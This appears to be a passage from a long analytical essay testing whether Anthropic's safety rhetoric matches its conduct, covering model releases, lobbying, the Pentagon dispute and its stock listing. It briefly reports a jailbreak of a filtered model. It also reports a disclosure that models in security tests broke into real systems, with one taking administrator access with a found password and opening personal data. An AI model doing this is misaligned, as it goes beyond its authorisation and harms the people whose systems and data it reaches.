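The public waited nine weeks, until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters. Anthropic gave its existing partners Claude Mythos 5, which AWS (2026) described as the same model without those filters. When Fable's filters detect a risky request about hacking or biology, the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that, in early data, at least 95% of sessions never triggered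 this switch. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped to attack the filters for thousands of hours in total, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one trick that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic expected somebody eventually would, so it also kept customers' data for 30 days to spot attacks.

In April, Anthropic said it was waiting for safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous answers. It released Fable once it thought it had them. If the delay had been about something else, the release would have matched that explanation only by coincidence or because the company did a good deal of extra engineering to make it match. However, Anthropic itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

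### Other reasons to hold Mythos back

Anthropic could have limited the release of Mythos Preview because it was short of computing power, even if it had no concerns about safety. Once partners had used up their free credits, Anthropic planned to charge them $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent and $125 per million the model wrote. Fable 5 went on sale at $10 and $50. If the price fell because the model had become cheaper to run, that would help explain why Anthropic could suddenly offer it to everybody.

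But Anthropic had chips it could have used for customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to its S-1, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. A company that was merely short of capacity could also have raised prices or limited each customer's use, and would have had little reason to pick out organisations that maintain critical software.

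Anthropic's pricing counts against the alternative explanation that Mythos was a premium product for favoured customers. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, so the partners probably paid little during those nine weeks, and it then sold much the same abilities to everyone at 60% less than the planned price. The partners' lasting privilege was the version without filters. Still, several partners were among the richest companies in the world, Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic, and early access may have tied important customers to Anthropic, which would benefit it later.

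Fear of lawsuits is harder to rule out. If criminals had used Mythos to shut down a hospital, the victims would probably have sued, so a company that cared only about avoiding damages in court would also have withheld the model from the public. Such a company would have less reason to pay for repairs to other people's software. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups, but that was trivial for a company that had raised $30 billion two months earlier.

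Commercial pressure more plausibly affected when the wait ended. Anthropic released Fable just over a week after confidentially filing for its stock market listing. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails", and that the company had wanted to make the model available safely "as soon as we could". She acknowledged that the filters would block some harmless requests at first, so Anthropic chose to risk annoying customers rather than delay longer. Test results from May would show whether the filters had only just become good enough or had been ready for weeks.

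The danger of the model explains more of the details, including the choice of partners, the filters and the stated condition for release, than any of these alternatives does. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue the nine-week delay cost the company, or whether it could have served the model to the public in April at all.

### The charge of hype and the case of GPT-2

Sceptics had already seen a company call its own model too risky to release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue almost any piece of text in passable prose, but released only a version less than a tenth the size. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Amodei, then one of OpenAI's research leaders, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

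Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was overreacting or looking for attention. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused the company of spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the work. Others welcomed the experiment because they wanted the field to make a habit of considering misuse before a release. OpenAI put out larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built their own copy with about $50,000 of computing power.

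The attention was useful to OpenAI, which set up its capped-profit company to attract investors a month after the announcement. But that doesn't prove publicity was the purpose. A cautious developer would also release a model in stages to see whether anyone abuses it, and would often find no abuse.

At least some independent experts gave the decision to restrict Mythos a more respectful hearing than GPT-2's critics had given OpenAI. Simon Willison, a software developer who often tests companies' claims about their models, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that restricting it "sounds necessary to me". GPT-2's critics had been asked to imagine a flood of fake news, but anybody could look up the security flaw in OpenBSD. OpenAI also had no clear way to make GPT-2 safer while it waited and could do little except watch for abuse, whereas Anthropic's partners could use the time to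 repair flaws.

Anthropic did publicise Mythos heavily, although, because of the leak, it didn't choose when the story began. It could have shared the model with the same partners more quietly. So the publicity theory may explain some of the announcement, but it doesn't explain why the company kept a valuable product off the market.

### When the government took over the decision

On the afternoon of 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The order didn't require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

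Officials had learned of a jailbreak that, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The company said that the demonstration it reviewed had exposed only minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. More than 100 cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

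Any company would have had to obey the order, so the period when nobody could use these models is not evidence that Anthropic cares about safety. Anthropic's conduct just before the order is more informative. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) describes a Politico report that officials had asked Amodei to withdraw Fable voluntarily and he had refused. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making "a bad decision".

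Amodei's refusal to withdraw Fable counts a little against the idea that Anthropic will hold back a model whenever someone raises a serious doubt. He had a good technical case, and withdrawing Fable while GPT-5.5 stayed on sale might not have made anybody safer. But he also had a new product and a stock market listing to protect, which gave him a commercial reason to refuse. Anthropic maintained that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law, which is consistent with objecting to this order.

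Anthropic's description of the danger had also changed. In April it stressed that Mythos Preview could do things with severe consequences for public safety. In June it argued that Fable's risks were comparable to those of models already on sale. The claims are consistent, because Fable had filters that Mythos Preview lacked, but each suited what the company wanted at the time.

Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. In a post quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". An administration official made a similar remark to Politico and called the company "politically naive". The warnings about Mythos therefore harmed Anthropic, although they were not meant to. If Amodei had foreseen this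 harm, the warnings would be strong evidence of his sincerity, but his statements in June suggest that the order surprised him.

On 26 June the government relaxed the controls on Mythos but not on Fable. The public regained access to a model of this class no later than 1 September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-5.6 from wide release at the government's request. This was formally voluntary, unlike Anthropic's shutdown. But the government had disabled Anthropic's best models two weeks earlier, after Anthropic turned down a request, so OpenAI's agreement is weak evidence of how dangerous its leaders thought GPT-5.6 was.

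### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who has worked for the AI safety group Encode, listed nine things that Anthropic had done in the past year and that he thought were at odds with its claims about safety. Amodei replied publicly and at length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets out both lists. Amodei had three different answers to Calvin's items:

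- **Ordinary business.** He said this of Anthropic's team for designing its own chips, its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. He added that all four predated his September call to slow the frontier.
- **Necessary flexibility.** This was his defence of dropping the promise to pause, and of a second, weaker safety framework that, according to Calvin, contains nothing binding about models used inside the company.
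- **Mistakes, or at least things Anthropic could have handled better.** They were a letter telling Congress that break-ins by Claude were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration; the comment "you can't do safety from second place"; and a draft federal bill that would have overridden some state laws.

Amodei then gave his own list of choices that he said had been "very costly to us commercially". The list included the delay of Mythos, strict filters against biological weapons, the dispute with the Pentagon, support for state laws and for export controls, and the refusal to sell to companies based in China. He also cited Anthropic's detailed safety reports, an essay on AI policy, and a recent contribution of stock to a public benefit fund.

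Other sources support much of Calvin's list. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) confirms the chip project and dates the announcement to early August. Calvin's figure for computing deals was, if anything, too low, since Downing reports that the S-1 describes about $800 billion of contracts. The S-1 also supports Calvin's point about internal spending, although research and development spending covers safety research as well as work on faster progress. The 26% figure probably comes from the measures of AI development that Anthropic published in September, which Wheatley describes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). If so, Calvin could use it against Anthropic only because Anthropic had disclosed it.

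Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, confirmed in a post that the company had circulated the draft bill and said it would revise the part about state laws (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

Amodei's reply about dates is weaker than it sounds. A contract signed in the spring can't have contradicted a speech he had not yet given, but Anthropic had been warning about a race since long before September. The conduct also continued after the speech. In early November an outside group found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Amodei's reply also invokes the race to the top, which is a stronger defence. That argument would justify the chips and the contracts,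 but also almost any amount of growth.

His own examples are real too, but some reveal more than others. The Pentagon dispute is among the strongest. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and refused a contract that allowed "any lawful purpose". In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and in early March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which prohibited defence contractors from using Claude in their government work. Anthropic also gained users, because many people switched from ChatGPT to Claude when OpenAI accepted similar terms, but it could hardly have counted on that when it refused.

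The filters against biological weapons are a sacrifice, because they use computing power and annoy legitimate customers. Supporting export controls is a less convincing one, because the controls also hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices on Amodei's list cost Anthropic a substantial amount. He also thinks that "legitimate other consideration" forced several of them, in ways the public can't always see. Where that is true, Anthropic would have made the same choice even if it cared less about safety, or not at all.

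Amodei argued that his items far outweigh Calvin's, but neither man was trying to draw a fair sample, so their lists don't show how often Anthropic chooses safety over revenue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety and revenue conflicted in 100 of Anthropic's decisions last year. Amodei could fill his list of nine, and Calvin could fill his, whether the company chose safety in 20 of those decisions or in 80. Counting items also gives a careless comment the same weight as an $800 billion set of contracts.

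The public lists include only what Calvin or Amodei knew about and was willing to mention. Calvin can't list a safety test that staff quietly shortened, and Amodei may be unable to discuss a product that Anthropic abandoned because it was too dangerous. The record is relatively good for model releases, but even there, outsiders know of only a few models that Anthropic held back, while it has released well over a dozen since 2023. Some of the others may have raised no serious concerns, in which case releasing them promptly wasn't careless.

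A fairer test would start with every model Anthropic trained in a given period, whether or not anyone had complained about it. For each model, an outside reviewer would need the planned and actual release dates, the concerns staff raised, and the reasons managers gave for accepting or overruling them. Anthropic presumably has most of these records, and embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposed in September could examine them without publishing trade secrets.

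## Calls for regulation compared with lobbying and political cost

Unlike a company's decision to withhold a model, a law also binds its competitors, so a company may lobby for one to protect the public or to hold those competitors back. Since a company with either motive would tell a Senate committee that AI needs rules, a fair test of the regulatory capture theory requires examining the details of what companies seek.

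A company trying to capture regulation would be likely to ask for:

- rules that its rivals find harder to meet than it does, such as an expensive licence
- weak duties on itself
- a federal law that cancels stricter state laws, which lawyers call preemption

A company worried about catastrophe would accept rules that slow it down, want someone it doesn't control to enforce them, and keep supporting them when they become expensive. It might still prefer one federal law to fifty state laws, so its support for preempting state laws is suspicious mainly when the federal law would be weaker than the laws it replaces.

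### OpenAI since its call for licences

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted independent audits. Established businesses have often used licences to keep out competitors, but Altman asked the senators to spare smaller companies and open-source projects, and OpenAI repeated this in a post the following week. A start-up would have needed a licence only once it was big enough to threaten OpenAI, so the threshold could reflect concern for safety or a wish to limit competition.

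A month later, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act. In a 2022 paper, the company had told them, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," although people could put it to risky uses. The high-risk label would have required testing, documentation and human oversight. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 no longer suggested that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. Altman had also said in May that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply, but he took this back within days.

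Altman could defend both positions because GPT-3 was weak and he wanted licences for much more powerful models. A California bill, SB 1047, tested that defence in 2024 because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required their developers to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut the models down. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. State senator Scott Wiener, its author, replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions in the letter.

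A federal licence would have met OpenAI's objection, but the company was moving away from that idea. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI, The Washington Post reported.

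If the licence had been a plan to keep out rivals, 2025 would have been a better time to push for it, because OpenAI was richer and had more rivals by then. Altman may have changed his mind, or adjusted to an administration that disliked AI regulation. OpenAI seems to favour regulation in general but resist particular laws when they are close to passing, and its record fits that pattern better than it fits a plan to keep out rivals.

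California's next bill, SB 53, was much milder. It required large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have avoided duplicate paperwork but also let a voluntary agreement replace a legal duty. The same month, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, who was working on the bill for Encode, for his communications about it. OpenAI said it was investigating whether Musk funded its critics. Calvin denied any such funding and thought the company was using Musk's lawsuit to intimidate supporters of the bill.

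OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and campaigns against state AI laws. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump, and Kahn describes him as its largest single donor. Brockman says his donations serve OpenAI's mission. Because the money is his own, it is better evidence about him than about Altman. Still, he was funding opponents of rules far weaker than the licence Altman had requested.

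### Anthropic and the state laws

In July 2024, Anthropic asked California's legislators to amend SB 1047 by scrapping a planned state agency and preventing the state from penalising developers before any harm had occurred. The legislators made several of the changes it requested. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that he was not certain. This was weak support, but Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, while Musk supported it. Newsom vetoed it in September.

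Amodei described a larger role for himself in a long post on 7 December 2026, which 华尔街见闻's Chinese news report *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) covers in detail. He had expected the governor to veto the bill unless at least one big AI company was neutral or supportive. He says he drafted several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and phoned the governor. Some readers were outraged that the head of an AI company had helped design the law that would govern it.

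They have a point, since the changes weakened the bill. But a company that only wanted to avoid regulation could have stayed silent and let its competitors kill the bill. Amodei's account is also fairly easy to check, because Wiener and Newsom took part in these conversations and neither has much reason to protect him.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. This required little sacrifice, because Anthropic already published a safety policy and reports on its models. xAI had released Grok 4 two months earlier without a safety report, so the law would oblige a competitor to do what Anthropic was already doing. Anthropic could have endorsed the bill to promote a race to the top, or simply to raise its rivals' costs.

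Anthropic's later lobbying is more informative. According to 华尔街见闻, Amodei says that Anthropic pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that it played a key part in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois. It also paid for opposition to Leading the Future, and in February 2026 gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. A company seeking regulatory capture would be expected to lobby against stricter state laws, unless those laws burdened its competitors much more than itself. It would be useful to compare the bills Anthropic requested in each state with the ones it got.

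### Sacks's accusation and Amodei's answer

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has for years accused AI companies of seeking regulatory capture. In 2023 he made the charge against the leading companies in general. He later accused Anthropic in particular of a "sophisticated regulatory capture" strategy based on spreading fear, and of using state laws to introduce "Woke AI" indirectly.

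Sacks and Amodei argued directly in August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Sacks said that Anthropic wanted rules so strict that only it could easily comply with them, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models. He wrote that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He also argued that models would wait for approval while China raced ahead. Sacks summarized the disagreement by saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while he and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

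Amodei answered that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as capture, while most other people see it as a restraint on corporations. He thought both views were too simple and that the answer "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of." He said that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models.

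The exemptions matter because regulatory capture often works through fixed costs. Suppose complying with a law costs every company $20 million a year. A start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would spend a fifth of it on compliance, while Anthropic, which was on course for $65 billion a year that August, would spend about 0.03%. Exempting the start-up removes Anthropic's advantage.

However, an exemption for small companies doesn't help a large one that gives away its models. A developer can't switch off a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so a rule requiring a shutdown switch is much harder for Meta to follow with its open models than for Anthropic to follow with Claude. Amodei says he favours rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. A bill's treatment of these models is a better test of Sacks's charge than whether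 it exempts start-ups.

Anthropic did a poor job of keeping its regulators friendly, which would be surprising if it was trying to capture them. Kahn contrasts it with Meta, Amazon and Apple, whose leaders flattered Trump or gave money to his causes. Anthropic hired several officials from the Biden administration, and Amodei stopped using two law firms that had reached settlements with Trump. Anthropic hired Republicans and a lobbying firm close to Trump only after a dispute that had threatened the whole company.

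### The dispute with the Pentagon

The US military had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic already permitted some offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

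Judge Rita Lin set out what happened next in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026):

- On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop anyone affiliated with the department from working with it. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.
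- On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.
- On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.
- On 3 March, Hegseth formally made the designation. The next morning, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

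Hegseth made his threat before Amodei refused, so Amodei knew roughly what Anthropic could lose. The $200 million was small for a company that had just raised $30 billion. The threat was more serious because Amazon and Google, which Anthropic depends on for computing power, are both military contractors. The refusal is therefore much better evidence of motive than the decision to hold back Claude in 2022, when nobody knew how much a chatbot could earn.

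The case also made some of Amodei's private messages public. In emails to Michael between December and March, he argued, as he did in public, that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's "true objective" was to "seize veto power" over military operations, and he dismissed its stance as "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael said that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. That sounds like a veto, but only over the two uses Anthropic wanted to forbid. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other part in military decisions. Anthropic also offered to leave, which a company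 seeking power over the Pentagon would have little reason to do.

Anthropic also had more practical reasons to refuse. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads a group that lobbies for AI regulation, told Kahn that giving in might have alienated Anthropic's employees, who are hard to replace, and some of its customers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so the refusal probably impressed people the company would like to hire. Still, refusing on 26 February just to improve recruitment would have been reckless.

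The eventual cost is hard to measure. Anthropic told the court that if the measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and that its 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a government contract. Anthropic made these estimates when it needed to show harm to win its case. Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, which limited the damage. Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, though the measures may still have cost it billions.

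Two courts reached different conclusions, partly because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She threw out the designation made under the first law, along with the broader bans. She noted that a four-page memo contained the government's entire rationale, and that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it.

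On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Under the two rulings, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems but could not cut Anthropic off from the rest of the government and its contractors. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

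The conduct of Anthropic's leaders is strong evidence that they will risk a great deal of money for a principle they have stated, though neither ruling was about whether they were sincere. But the principle concerned how customers use Claude, including whether it may pick targets, and not how quickly Anthropic builds its successors. On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy took effect without the old promise to pause.

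### The leaked federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act was itself moderate. An early version in June would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

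Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft much weaker, for several reasons:

- **Evaluators.** Both bills required outside evaluators to assess AI companies. In Anthropic's draft the evaluators needed no licence and could certify themselves. The companies could also pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.
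- **Blocking a model.** The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft didn't tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
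- **State laws.** Both bills would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- **Later changes.** The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model. Only Congress could tighten the rules.

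Hashim thought Anthropic's draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on the risks of models escaping or automating AI research. But overall the draft fits two of the three predictions of capture, because it would have placed light duties on Anthropic and overridden state laws, including the Illinois law that Amodei was proud of having helped to pass.

The draft doesn't fit the other prediction, which counts against Sacks's accusation that Anthropic wants rules that are too strict. Cheap audits and a government that can rarely block a model would not keep anybody out of the market. Anthropic's critics in the safety movement accuse it of wanting rules that are too weak, and on this bill the evidence supports them.

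Hashim explains this as Anthropic trying to protect itself after an unpredictable government had attacked it. The company's fear of the government was reasonable, given the retaliation that Lin had ruled illegal and the June export controls on its best models. Fear of abuse is a good reason to make officials go to court, but it does little to justify letting evaluators certify themselves, because an independent licensing body could have protected Anthropic from politicians without making the audits so easy.

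Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the critics in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He said that Anthropic still wanted Congress to override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He said the company would make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators, and that it had taken the risk thresholds from California law and was willing to reconsider them. He wanted a court to act quickly on blocking models, as courts do on dangerous workplaces and chemicals, while guarding against abuse.

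Mowshowitz objected that workplaces and chemicals pose ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down before arguing about it. He also pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the company might be the only outsider able to tell the government that something was wrong.

The company's descriptions of the draft also changed. In October a spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented Anthropic's published proposals, which were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". In his December post, Amodei said that the text was not even a first draft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that some congressional offices had asked what Anthropic's proposals would look like as legislation, and that his staff had gone further than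 they were meant to. Amodei accepted responsibility for letting the text look like a complete bill and for its broad wording on state laws. He also said he had never read it, because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law. He said that for a serious attempt he would have read every word twice, as he had with SB 1047, and spent weeks in Washington.

If that is true, the draft is weak evidence of what Amodei personally wants and better evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists assumed the company would accept. A congressional office that received the text had no way of knowing that he hadn't read it. The offices' requests and the emails sent with the draft would show whether Anthropic presented it as an illustration or as something to pass. Amodei also promised in his post to lobby in person for strong rules in the coming months, so there should soon be a bill that he has read in full.

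## Anthropic's warnings before and during its stock market listing

Amodei says he never read the federal bill that his staff circulated. He had to take more care with Anthropic's registration statement, because the chief executive must sign it and investors can sue him personally if it misleads them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October, therefore shows how it describes the danger when its leaders risk liability for a misleading description.

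### What legal liability does to a warning

The Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares in a new listing sue if the S-1 contains an important false statement or is misleading because it leaves out a fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and if they win, the company owes them roughly what they lost. Anthropic and some of its shareholders sold about $81 billion of stock, so a serious mistake in the S-1 could be very expensive.

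The news site The State of AI argues that the listing changed what Anthropic's warnings meant. For five years, extinction had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because it set the company apart from its rivals. A risk factor in a prospectus, by contrast, is a legal statement about what managers think could go wrong.

That is right about reassurances, but only partly right about warnings, which securities law seldom punishes. Shareholders who sued after an AI disaster wrecked Anthropic's share price would have a much better case if the S-1 had left the danger out. Even if a chief executive privately thought extinction was nonsense, his lawyers would still tell him to mention it, especially after his own researchers had talked about it in public. The warning isn't empty talk, because leaving it out would be legally risky, but including it doesn't show that the chief executive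 believes it.

Companies have less freedom in describing events that have already happened. The federal appeals court for California has let shareholders sue Alphabet and Facebook for presenting problems as mere possibilities when they had already occurred. That may be why parts of the S-1 are so specific about the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that four of its models had got into other organisations' real systems. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

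### Coxon's resignation and the charge of a publicity stunt

Anthropic had confidentially sent the SEC a first draft of its listing documents on 1 June, and lawyers were still working on it when Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post. He accused both of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence" and "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reported that the post had drawn 104 million views by the next day.

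Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. According to a summary posted that night by the journalist Ali (2026), Hubinger said people inside the company genuinely believed AI could kill all humans. He put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%.

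The episode would have been an odd publicity stunt, because Anthropic sells itself to businesses as the careful AI developer. Coxon said the company was behaving irresponsibly, and Hubinger said it didn't know how to solve the problem it was founded to solve. Still, enough people suspected a stunt that Coxon denied it in his own post. The suspicion had some basis, since Anthropic was about to ask investors for tens of billions of dollars and the episode made its technology look extraordinarily powerful.

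A staged resignation would also have been badly timed. US securities rules restrict what a company may say while it prepares to sell shares, to stop it from drumming up demand outside the prospectus, so Anthropic's announcement in June was a few lines long. Staging a resignation would have put the whole offering at legal risk for publicity that such a famous company hardly needed. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published two days after Coxon quit, called the possible end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how the lawyers would word it.

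Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November. They opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity."* (2026). The warnings didn't make the listing fail, which is compatible with Serazio's view that fear helps to sell AI whether or not anyone intends it. But nobody at Anthropic could have been sure of that result in September, and the shares might have sold for more if Coxon had stayed quiet.

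Coxon also left ten weeks before his colleagues could begin selling their stock. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its stock, an average of about $44 million each. Coxon had joined only that year and had probably earned much less than the average, so it is hard to estimate how much he gave up. Hubinger gave up nothing by posting, but he risked his job. Reuters still described him as an Anthropic researcher three weeks later. Either the company tolerates such candour or it thought punishing him would look even worse.

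This is good evidence about Coxon and Hubinger but only indirect evidence about Amodei. Still, it makes it harder to believe that fear of AI is a story Anthropic's managers invented for outsiders, because the researchers seem to take it more seriously than the company's marketing suggests.

### How the S-1 describes extinction

Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that "Concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders, including government officials and others in the industry, that "sufficiently advanced" AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't use appropriate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints the full sentence, which is the most quoted in the filing.

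In this sentence of the S-1, Anthropic reports that unnamed people are worried, without saying that it shares their concern. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the whole document, complained that existential risk appears "briefly only in the passive voice" and that Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as it could (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The sentence also omits the estimate of Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

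NPR quotes a possibly more direct warning from an amended version of the prospectus, that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies don't develop and deploy it responsibly. NPR's quotation leaves out the start of the sentence, so Anthropic may have attributed this claim to other people too.

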